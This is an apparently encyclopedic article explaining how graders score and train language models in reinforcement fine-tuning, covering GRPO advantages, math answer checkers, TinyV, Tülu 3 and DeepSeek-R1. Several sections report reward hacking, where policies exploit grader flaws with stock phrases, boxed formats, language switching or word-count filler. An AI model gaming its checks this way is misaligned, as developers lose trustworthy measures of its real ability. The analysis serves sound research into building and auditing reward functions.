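# Graders as reward functions for reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

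## What a grader is and how its score trains a model

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a stage of training in which a language model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an optimisation algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring program is called a grader or, in many papers, a verifier. Some graders are a few lines of fixed code that compare the model's final answer with a stored one. Others run a program that the model wrote, or use a second language model to judge the first model's text.

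Researchers first wrote graders to score benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions they use to compare models. They now use the same programs to train models. Training on automatic correctness checks is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that most open reasoning models rely on it.

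In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. The prompt is the task it receives, such as "What is 3/4 minus 1/4?", and a response is one complete output, including reasoning, that the policy samples for that prompt. Sampling is random, so one prompt can yield many different responses. The reference answer is the stored correct answer, here 1/2. The reward is the number that training is meant to raise, which in reinforcement fine-tuning is the grader's score.

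In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent acts many times in a changing environment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the language-model version is usually much simpler: the prompt is the starting state, the whole response counts as a single action, and the reward is one number given at the end. A score of 1 on a thousand-word solution therefore doesn't show which of its sentences led to that score.

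### One function, two uses

Stripped to its core, a grader for questions with short answers looks like this:

```
def grade(response, reference):
    answer = extract_final_answer(response)
    return 1.0 if answer == reference else 0.0
```

Graders used in practice replace the simple equality test with a more lenient check, such as symbolic comparison, and some return scores between 0 and 1. They still take a response and a reference and return a number.

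To evaluate a model on 500 questions, a researcher samples a response to each, scores the responses with the function and averages the scores. An average of 0.62 means 62% accuracy, and the evaluation leaves the model unchanged. The researcher can use the same function, without changing its code, to train the model. The function scores responses to training questions, and an optimiser uses those scores to alter the model so that the next batch of responses scores higher.

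Current software lets the same grader serve for both training and evaluation. In the training toolkit described in Thinking Machines' *Customizing Benchmarks*, benchmarks and training datasets produce the same kind of environment object, and the same call returns the reward in both. Prime Intellect's Verifiers library bundles a set of tasks, the tools around the model and a reward function into one package for both uses. The idea is older than these libraries. When OpenAI announced a reinforcement fine-tuning service in December 2024, *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses*, in the newsletter Interconnects, called evaluation the "natural bridge" to the service's graders. It cited the precedent of Meta's Llama 3.1, whose developers had checked answers to a mathematics benchmark with a mix of Python code and a language-model judge.

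A researcher who sees an odd benchmark score can read the transcripts to find out what went wrong, but an optimiser receives only the score.

### The contrast with human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that became famous with ChatGPT, instead takes its reward from a model of human preferences. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The standard recipe at the time of ChatGPT used about 100,000 such comparisons. Finally, they train the policy to raise the reward model's score. A reward model needs no reference answer, so it can score a poem or a letter of apology. But its score is only an estimate of what people would prefer, and a policy trained against it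 for long enough tends to produce text that the reward model overrates. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives this as a reason for using fixed rules instead of learned reward models to check mathematics, code and logic. The company used preference-trained reward models for general requests, and only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. A grader that consults a language model falls between fixed rules and a reward model, because it may have a reference answer to work from but a neural network still determines the score.

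### One training step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced, is a common way to use scores to update a model. The older method, proximal policy optimization, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict a response's score. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses. One GRPO step works as follows.

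1. The current policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, *DeepSeek-R1* used 16.
2. The grader scores each response, which gives the rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The quotient is the response's advantage.
5. The optimiser raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one.

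In symbols, the advantage of response i is:

```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

Take a group of eight responses to a hard question. One is correct and scores 1; the other seven score 0. The mean is 1/8, or 0.125. The variance is 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.109, and its square root, the population standard deviation, is about 0.331. The correct response gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero, as they always do: one large push up balances seven small pushes down. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, 0.354, gives +2.47 and −0.35.)

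The same arithmetic for other groups of eight shows how the size of the push depends on company:

| Correct responses | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

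The first and last rows are the most important because they show what happens when all eight responses score the same. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the scores have no effect on the update, whether the responses were all wrong or all right. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even when the grader makes no mistakes, and that one variant of the algorithm, DAPO, filters them out.

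So the policy has to succeed sometimes before it can learn to succeed more often. If it solves a question once in a hundred tries, a group of eight responses contains no correct one about 92% of the time. That falls to about 85% for a group of 16 and about 53% for a group of 64.

In step 5, the algorithm assigns the response's advantage to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the response, so a good step in a correct solution and the pointless detour before it both get +2.65. Two restraints limit how much the model changes. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance in the favoured direction. A separate penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. This penalty can be weak. When DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning, it set the penalty's coefficient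 to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves, an effect researchers still argue about. The division triples the raw differences in the group with one correct response but only doubles them in the evenly split group. A variant named Dr. GRPO leaves the division out to remove this bias. Lambert points out that a hard question on which only one or two samples are correct may be the one most worth learning from, and without the division it counts for less.

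These steps work the same way wherever the scores come from. The original GRPO experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model in step 2, but fixed rules can be used instead. The scale of the scores doesn't matter either. Scores of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as scores of −5 and +5, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. The advantages depend only on which responses the grader scored above others in the group, and by how much relative to the spread. The optimiser therefore can't detect when the grader has ranked the wrong responses higher.

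### Wrong scores

A grader that only accepts or rejects can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a correct response that the grader rejects. The small function above makes this error if the reference answer is "1/2" and the response ends in "0.5", since the two strings differ. A false positive is a wrong response that the grader accepts. Gupta and Joshi give an extreme example from research on language-model judges, in which a judge approves a response consisting of a single colon. The false negative rate is the share of correct responses that the grader rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts.

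Both definitions depend on what the designer means by "correct." If the designer wants sound reasoning but the grader checks only the final answer, a lucky guess that matches is a false positive.

The worked example shows how each kind of grader error affects a single update. If all eight responses are wrong and the grader accepts one, that response gets +2.65, the same as a correct solution would have got. If two of the eight are correct and the grader rejects one, the rejected solution gets −0.38 instead of +1.73, so the optimiser makes a correct solution less likely. If only one is correct and the grader rejects it, all eight responses get the same score and the group provides no training signal.

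False positives repeated over many training steps can lead to reward hacking, in which the grader's score rises but the policy gets no better at the intended task. NIST, the United States standards institute, describes the problem as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. The term doesn't imply that the model wants anything, since an update rule that makes accepted responses more frequent is enough to cause reward hacking.

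### Why a good benchmark grader can fail in training

Suppose a grader wrongly accepts any response that ends in a certain stock phrase, and the policy ends one response in a thousand that way. The flaw would raise a benchmark score by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little to change a leaderboard. An audit of a few hundred responses would probably miss it.

Training gives the policy far more chances to exploit the flaw. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on 32 questions per step with 16 responses each, which is 512 responses a step and about 5.3 million graded responses in total. At one in a thousand, the phrase would appear roughly every other step at the start. If the rest of its group had failed, the response containing it would get the largest possible advantage, and the next batch would contain the phrase slightly more often. The grader's false positive rate on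 the policy's current output climbs even though its code has not changed, because that output is moving towards whatever the grader accepts. Once every response contains the phrase, every response scores 1 and every advantage is zero, so the scores no longer push the policy away from it.

Training doesn't amplify every grader flaw this way. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive "exploitable" only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A trigger that the policy never produces does no harm. Random errors, which don't depend on the response, give the policy no pattern to learn and mostly just slow training. Accuracy alone therefore predicts little about the trained policy. Two graders that are each wrong 2% of the time can lead to very different policies, depending on whether their mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can reproduce.

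False negatives also shape the policy, though usually in less dramatic ways. They often leave benchmark rankings unchanged, because a checker that rejects unusual formatting lowers every model's score by a few points. In training, the same checker teaches the policy to use the format it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that learned to append a boxed answer because the checker looked for one. They also cite a test in which a deliberately faulty checker rejected English, and policies switched to Chinese.

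How far a grader's measured accuracy falls during training is less certain than the argument suggests. In one study in the survey, a grader that worked without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models, but only 17% of those from strong ones. That study did no training, and Gupta and Joshi treat the equivalent claim for graders with a reference answer as a hypothesis. They also cite a learned reward model that resisted a deliberate attack in a static test but was reward-hacked once a policy trained against it. *DeepSeekMath* had already allowed for this kind of problem with a variant of the method in which the reward model kept training on the policy's newest responses, mixed with 10% of older data. A grader made of fixed code stays the same during training unless an engineer rewrites it.

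A grader written as fixed code can still be open to reward hacking, because a compiler or a handful of tests only partly checks whether a program does its job. Gupta and Joshi quote an earlier survey according to which verifiable rewards effectively eliminate reward hacking, since a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker, but this is true only of what those tools check. People who build training tasks still seem concerned about reward hacking. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that supply training environments, and they consistently named robustness against it as a mark of quality. Some of them sell such environments and have a reason to stress the point, though the laboratories that buy them presumably have less.

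If a developer trains a policy against a grader and then evaluates it with the same grader, any loophole the policy learned to exploit will also raise its benchmark score and look like progress. For this reason, Gupta and Joshi recommend that developers log an oracle reward, a more trusted correctness label that the optimiser does not use, during training. If the training reward keeps rising while the oracle reward stalls or falls, the policy is probably learning to exploit the grader's mistakes.

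## Checking mathematical answers

Competition mathematics suits automatic grading because even a page-long solution can end in one short expression. Directly comparing the text of that expression with a stored answer can fail, though, because a model may write one half as 1/2, 0.5 or, in LaTeX (the typesetting language models commonly use for mathematics), `\frac{1}{2}`. Since 2021, researchers have written checkers that recognise more and more of these equivalent forms.

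### From string matching to algebra

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. They made plain string matching workable by standardizing the format of the reference answers. Every solution puts its final answer inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, where a program can find it. Probabilities are written as simplified fractions, polynomial terms run from the highest degree down, and a product such as 5x is never written 5*x. The checker ignores spaces, accepts answers with or without units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same, and allows the factors of a polynomial in any order. Hendrycks and colleagues thought these rules covered nearly every equivalent form that would come up in practice.

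A list of rules covers only differences that someone foresaw. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's mathematics model Minerva, added a more general test with SymPy, an open-source algebra library for Python. The checker converts both answers to SymPy expressions, subtracts one from the other and simplifies the difference. If that is zero, the answers are equal, so 2(x + 1) matches 2x + 2 without any rule about brackets. On MATH, this raised Minerva's scores by only about one percentage point.

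The same paper includes its grading code for a second set of 272 university course problems, which shows how easily a checker can get simple arithmetic wrong. The function treats two numbers as equal if their difference is less than 1% of their mean. For 5 and 5, the difference is 0 and the threshold is 0.05, so the answer passes. For −5 and −5, the threshold is −0.05, and 0 is not less than that. As printed, the function therefore rejects a negative answer that matches the reference exactly, and it also rejects 0 when the reference is 0. The code used for the published scores may have been different, but errors like this are hard to notice in a benchmark average.

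By 2024, Meta was using a language model as the last of three checks when it scored Llama 3.1 on MATH, according to its description quoted in Interconnects. It tried exact match first, then SymPy, and then used a judge with a fixed prompt about equality for the complex expressions that remained. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives examples of equivalent answers that SymPy failed to match. One pair was −4ni and −4in, with the imaginary unit in upright type in one answer and italics in the other. Another was a probability density written with its factors in a different order. The project used OpenAI's o3 for the equivalence check instead.

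### How a current checker works

*Math-Verify*, an open-source checker from Hugging Face, finds the answer in the response, converts it into a mathematical object, and compares that object with the reference answer. Most other checkers use the same three stages.

Math-Verify searches for the answer with a series of patterns, from the most specific format to the loosest. If a pattern matches in several places, it tries the last one first, and it keeps the first match that it can convert. Loose patterns find correct answers in unexpected places, but they can also pick up a number that the model didn't give as its answer. The checker in *Entropy Regularization* (2026) takes the last boxed expression or, if there is none, looks for a phrase such as "the final answer is". If it finds neither, it doesn't fall back to the last number in the response, because a number from the working could match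 the reference by accident. According to Gupta and Joshi, answer extraction alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

The next step is normalisation, in which the checker removes dollar signs, spaces, text wrappers, units and commas in numbers such as 10,000. It may also repair sloppy LaTeX such as `\frac13`. *Entropy Regularization* normalises both answers under two sets of conventions and accepts a match under either. The checker then parses the cleaned string into a typed expression, such as a number, an equation, a set, an interval or a matrix. Math-Verify converts 10% to 0.1 and reduces "x = 1" to 1 at this stage.

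The comparison runs from cheap tests to expensive ones. In outline:

```
def equivalent(answer, reference):
    a, r = normalise(answer), normalise(reference)
    if a == r:
        return True
    if is_number(a) and is_number(r) and abs(a - r) < 1e-6:
        return True
    try:
        return simplify(parse(a) - parse(r)) == 0   # give up after 5 seconds
    except (ParseError, Timeout):
        return False
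```

Subtraction works for numbers and formulas, but not for every kind of answer. Math-Verify therefore compares finite sets element by element, intervals by their endpoints, and matrices by shape and then entry by entry.

The time limit is there because a model can write an expression that SymPy would take hours to simplify. *Entropy Regularization* allows five seconds. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark built on a university mathematics competition, marks an answer wrong if SymPy times out or cannot parse it, and describes the resulting grader as deterministic. If the limit is in seconds, the grader is not quite deterministic, since a slow or busy machine could reject an answer that a faster one accepts.

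### Three pairs of equal answers

The table shows what the main kinds of comparison do with three pairs.

| Reference | Response | String comparison | Subtraction | Comparison by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | Different, unless a rule covers it | 0: accepted | Accepted |
| {1, 2} | {2, 1} | Different | Not the number 0: rejected | Accepted |
| 90 degrees | 0.5π | Different | 90 − 0.5π ≈ 88.43: rejected | Rejected, unless it converts units |

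A checker should easily match 0.5 with 1/2, but it can fail before it compares them. *Min-k Sampling* (2026), a paper about text generation, compares MATH answers as strings and then as decimal numbers. Its search pattern for extracting an answer captures the text between "The final answer is" and the next full stop. As printed, the pattern also stops at a decimal point and turns 0.5 into 0, so the checker rejects a correct response when the reference is 1/2 and accepts a wrong one when the reference is 0. Fractions with endless decimals are a separate problem. With a tolerance of one in a million, 0.333333 counts as equal to 1/3 but 0.333 doesn't, and whether 0.333 deserves credit depends on how much precision the question asked for.

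Subtraction fails for the second pair because taking a set away from an equal set leaves the empty set, not the number zero. A checker that supports sets can compare them correctly if it recognises the answers as sets. But models often write "1, 2" without braces, and from the characters alone, "(1, 2)" can mean either a point in the plane, where order matters, or all the numbers between 1 and 2.

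The angle is the hardest of the three, because normalisation removes information needed for the comparison. Putnam-AXIOM's checker strips the word "degrees", and Math-Verify reduces "10 cm" to 10. Without the unit, the reference is 90 and the response is about 1.57, so algebra cannot show that they match. Dropping units also creates false positives, such as accepting 10 metres where the reference is 10 centimetres. A checker could convert degrees to radians, but an answer in radians may not be acceptable if the question specifies degrees. The scorer in *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) takes account of the angle unit that the question specifies, which requires information beyond the two answer strings.

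### Rescoring 3,751 models

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows how much these details can affect a public ranking. The leaderboard, which Hugging Face has since archived, scored models on 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems, among other tests. Each model saw five worked examples and had to end its response with the sentence from Minerva's evaluation, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A SymPy-based checker then parsed the answer.

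Many models solved the problem but didn't word the ending in the format Hugging Face's old checker required, so it found no answer. It also couldn't parse some percentages, matrices and intervals, and it didn't accept 0.333333 as equal to 1/3 or "k = 1" as equal to 1. Hugging Face replaced it with Math-Verify and rescored all 3,751 models ever submitted. On average, a model was credited with 61 more correct answers, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. The gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), where answers are often sets of solutions, and a few models gained almost 90 points on those subjects.

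The errors had affected some models more than others. Scores for Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, more than doubled. DeepSeek's almost tripled, because its models usually put their answers in `\boxed{}`, the format that MATH uses and that the old checker couldn't read. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, with Qwen derivatives just below them. In the overall ranking, which combined several benchmarks, the top four stayed where they were, but some models further down rose by 200 places or more.

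Hugging Face was testing its own product, and it reported how many more answers Math-Verify accepted but not how many of those were wrong. A checker that accepted every answer would have shown a larger gain. The published examples are mostly plain parsing failures, though, so most of the increase is probably real. Qwen's checker seems to offer much of the same improvement. In the library's own comparison on MATH, one older checker gave a score of 8.0%, Qwen's gave 12.9%, and Math-Verify gave 13.3%.

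### Four checkers and the same answers

Leaderboard scores reflect both the checker's mistakes and the models' habits. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) isolated the checker's mistakes by using rewritten reference answers instead of model outputs. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, about 3,000 from existing datasets and 2,000 synthetic. Some rewrites cannot change an answer's value, such as adding a trailing newline or replacing `\frac` with its larger variant `\dfrac`, so rejecting one is a false negative, and no human needs to adjudicate. Others change the value, for instance by adding 1, so accepting the result is a false positive. Four checkers produced 307,420 verdicts in total.

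| Checker | Equal rewrites accepted | Rewrites counted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line | 95.2% | 28,570 | Spaces and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Cascade: string, then number, then SymPy | 87.3% | 31,266 | Unreduced fractions that it failed to parse (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | 31,266 | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
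| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 22,953 | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |

An earlier report found that one evaluation tool accepts only about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed this to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. In Xin's results, most of Math-Verify's failures had simpler causes. Both configurations accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Sets were harder to check. With LaTeX extraction, Math-Verify rejected 37.5% of the equal rewrites of sets, and the cascade returned no verdict on any of them. The string normaliser rejected about a quarter of the pairs that compared a fraction with an equal decimal.

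Xin's test, in which a string normaliser came first, measured something different from Hugging Face's, which had shown how much a better parser could recover. Xin gave each checker a bare answer, whereas the leaderboard's checker had to find the answer in a full response, which the string normaliser doesn't attempt. Xin also scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it claims to handle, so the four percentages are based on different groups of rewrites. Outside those kinds, the normaliser rejected every rewritten set. The 53.8% comes from a setting that Hugging Face recommends for reference answers that are simple numbers; for model responses, it recommends using both extractors together. Without the synthetic answers, the scores range from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the top two checkers swap places.

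Xin's rewrites add stray full stops and newlines more often than models do, so these figures are not error rates on real responses. But "we scored answers with Math-Verify" is an incomplete description of an experiment, because the library's two configurations gave different results 49.9% of the time on the same set of equivalent rewrites.

The audit found one systematic false positive. The cascade accepts numbers within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller. Accepting these answers is wrong when a problem asks for an exact count. A policy would struggle to exploit this mistake, though, because it would first have to get within 0.01% of the right answer.

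### Correct answers among the rejections

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked for false negatives in real model output. They sampled four responses to each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a training collection, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and graded them with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. The researchers gave each of these to two language models, along with the question and the reference answer, and counted it as correct only if both models judged it correct. By that standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were right. The researchers read 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the verdict on one.

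The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and then in notation, such as an answer written as an interval when the reference used an inequality. In one source, a collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejections were mistaken.

The 38.5% is a share of rejections, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of model responses. The model wrote about a million responses, four to each of 250,000 problems, so the 87,000 mistaken rejections are under 9% of the total. This fits work by Huang and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, where rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct mathematical answers on average. Such errors matter more in training, because developers choose problems that the policy usually fails, where correct answers are few.

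### What false rejections do to a policy

To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with GRPO on 5,000 hard problems, sampling eight responses per problem. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected all eight responses for 50% of the problems. According to the language-model labels, 35% of the problems had no correct response. For the 15% that made up the difference, Prime Verifier had rejected every correct solution the policy produced, so these groups of responses gave no training signal. The gap narrowed later in training.

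Xu and colleagues then repaired the reward. TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they trained on labelled examples of mistaken and justified rejections, takes a second look at every response that Prime Verifier rejects, and adds about 6% to the cost of training. For this comparison they chose 5,000 problems on which they had already seen false negatives. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Test | Prime Verifier alone | With TinyV | Difference |
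|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | +10.04 |
| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% | +1.00 |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | −1.21 |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% | +0.75 |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% | +2.64 |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from the first row, HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the same team picked because rule-based checkers tend to misjudge their answers. On the other three tests together, the gain is about 0.2 points. A second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved by a similar amount overall (57.17% to 59.97%). Its gain also came mostly from HardVerify-Math, but it improved by nearly five points on AMC as well.

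The grading of these tests may bias the comparison in both directions. A language model graded HardVerify-Math, and TinyV was trained on language models' labels, so some of the ten points could come from leniency that the two share. Prime Verifier graded the other three tests, and it may have rejected correct answers in forms that only the TinyV-trained policy had learned to use. Gupta and Joshi also point out that Xu and colleagues did not report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that false negatives lower the accuracy that training reaches on problems with awkward answers and make little difference on others.

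Developers often avoid the issue by training only on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as whole numbers. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy this way, using 5,000 problems from such a dataset and Prime Verifier as the grader. It scored 53.01% on HardVerify-Math, lower than the score of the policy trained on problems with harder-to-check answers using the same faulty checker.

The advantage formula also explains how policies learned to box their answers for the checker. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, two with the answer in a box and two with it in a closing sentence. If the checker reads only boxes, the boxed solutions receive an advantage of +1.73, while the other two receive −0.58, the same as the four wrong responses. After enough such groups, the policy puts its answers in boxes, and its score rises without any improvement in mathematics.

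Learning a format does no harm if the developer wants that format, and Hugging Face recommends using training to teach it. Its advice is stricter for rewards than for benchmarks. It suggests turning off the repair of malformed LaTeX so that the policy earns credit only for valid notation. By default, Math-Verify also rejects the response 1 < x < 2 when the reference is the interval (1, 2), even though the two mean the same. This rule prevents a policy asked to solve an inequality from earning the reward by copying the inequality from the question.

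### When the reference answer is wrong

A perfect checker still gives bad rewards if the stored answer is wrong. The two labelling models in the TinyV audit came across three questions with wrong stored answers, but the true number could be much higher, since their task was to compare responses with the stored answers, not to solve the problems.

The damage from a wrong reference answer depends on the error. If a typing error turns 27 into 72, hardly any response will match it, and the question will contribute almost nothing to training. If the reference contains a common mistake, some responses will make the same mistake, and training will favour them over correct ones. Errors in references written by another language model are more likely to be of this second kind.

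In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Zhu and Kang tested this case by using a model's own wrong answers as references. They found that 16.4% of the answers first marked wrong were in fact right, because the original reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. In training, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references grew, by 1.5 points on average over five mathematics benchmarks when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Only rechecking the reference answers helped; a mathematical correction for noisy rewards did not, even when the researchers gave it the true error rates.

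## Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

Two published recipes made checks like these a standard way to train language models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released Tülu 3 in November 2024, and DeepSeek-AI released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the method still goes by the name Tülu 3 gave it, and Gupta and Joshi credit DeepSeek-R1 with making it popular.

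### Tülu 3: ten points for a correct answer

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", which they describe as ordinary RLHF with a checking function in place of the reward model. They didn't claim that the idea was new, since other researchers had already trained models on mathematical answers alone or on the results of running code. But they added a mix of several kinds of check, used as the last stage in training a general assistant. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models first on example responses, then on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and finally on verifiable rewards.

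For a prompt x and a response y, training maximises this quantity:

```
reward = v(x, y) − β · KL

v(x, y) = 10   if the check passes
           0   otherwise
```

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how much more likely the policy is to write its responses than the model it started from, and β sets how much that drift reduces the reward. Lambert and colleagues chose the reward of 10 for a correct answer after pilot experiments and didn't tune it further. The final 8-billion-parameter model used a β of 0.05, which is a weak constraint because drift would cancel that reward only at a KL of 200. A 400-token response reaches that level if the policy makes each token about 1.65 times as likely, on average, as the starting model would. A separate 10-point penalty applies to responses that hit the length limit before they finish.

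The training set held 29,946 prompts of three kinds:

| Prompts | Number | Check |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 7,473 | Compare the last number in the response with the stored answer |
| MATH, competition problems | 7,500 | Look for the answer in three formats in turn, then compare |
| Instructions with a checkable constraint | 14,973 | Run a function written for that type of constraint |

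The third kind needs no reference answer. Lambert and colleagues took ordinary instructions and added constraints from the IFEval benchmark. It has 25 types of constraint, such as a minimum number of words, and a separate short function checks each type.

They optimised the reward with PPO, whose score-predicting network worked best when it started as a copy of a learned reward model, but the reward itself contained no preference score. The results before and after this last stage, in percent, were:

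| Test | 8B model | 70B model | 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Average of all tests at that size | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

These gains are small, apart from the 7.4 points on MATH for the largest model. Lambert and colleagues trained that model only on MATH problems, because it already solved nearly all of GSM8K and the constraint prompts had helped little in early runs. They stopped after 75 steps for lack of computing power, while the score was still rising. Preference training had earlier lowered the model's MATH score from 63.4% to 59.9%, so about half of the gain was a recovery of that loss.

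The small model's scores are also slightly inflated, because Lambert and colleagues saved a copy of it every 100 steps and kept the one that did best on MATH and IFEval, two of the tests in the table. But the model also improved from 33.0% to 35.4% on a mathematics test that they had set aside until the end, so the improvement in mathematics does seem to be real.

The checks gave no reward for refusing a harmful request. During this stage, the small model's score on a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to bypass a model's safeguards, fell from 69.7% to 62.0%. Its score over all six safety tests fell less, from 87.2% to 85.5%, and the largest model's safety score rose slightly.

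### Satisfying the constraint and nothing else

Lambert and colleagues found that a lower β let the policy drift further, which usually came with a lower average across all tests, even when the training reward did not fall. Some of their 8-billion-parameter runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K or 84.8% on IFEval, well above the released model, but these runs tended to do worse on other tests. They also published sample outputs from high-drift runs on the constraint prompts and described these outputs as over-optimised.

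The design of the constraint functions makes this outcome easy to understand. Take the instruction "Explain how vaccines work in at least 300 words." The check for it amounts to:

```
def at_least_n_words(response, n):
    return 10.0 if len(response.split()) >= n else 0.0
```

The function doesn't use the question about vaccines, so three hundred words of filler get the full 10 points, the same as a good explanation. Only the drift penalty favours the explanation. In a mathematics problem, the short answer depends on the whole question, so a policy can't easily pass the check while ignoring the task.

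Lambert and colleagues wrote a second test with 52 new constraints to see whether models had learned to follow constraints in general. The small model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on the new test. They conclude that models overfit to IFEval's list of constraints. Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size shows a similar gap. Reinforcement learning can't have caused most of the gap, because the scores before that stage were already 81.1% and 23.9%. Some of the new constraints also look harder, such as one that requires every word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

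### DeepSeek-R1: accuracy plus format

Tülu 3 used a correctness check to polish a finished assistant. DeepSeek-AI used one on a model that had seen no worked examples of how to respond. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with this reward:

```
reward = accuracy + format
```

The accuracy reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For mathematics, a program compares the boxed answer with the stored answer, and for competition programming, it runs the code against tests. The reasoning prompts described in *DeepSeek-R1* also include 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The policy receives the format reward for putting its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer, and neither reward depends on what the reasoning contains.

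The accuracy and format rewards have equal weight. If each is 0 or 1, a wrong answer in the right format scores the same as a correct answer in the wrong format. This matters only early in training, because once every response in a group uses the markers, the format reward no longer affects the advantages.

DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models in reasoning training partly because it had observed reward hacking both with models that score the final answer and with models that score each step. It also did not want to retrain the reward model to keep up with the policy, which would take a lot of computing power and complicate training.

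R1-Zero's main result was on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the majority answer from 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check and revise its own work, though no part of the reward was specifically for doing so.

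AIME suits this kind of grader unusually well. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so there is almost nothing to parse and a blind guess rarely succeeds. Accuracy jumped when DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement. The base model also mattered. Its training data contained many worked solutions, including some text written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek-AI concluded that reinforcement learning had unlocked abilities the base model already had. That conclusion became more plausible when later experiments found that even random rewards raised some models' scores.

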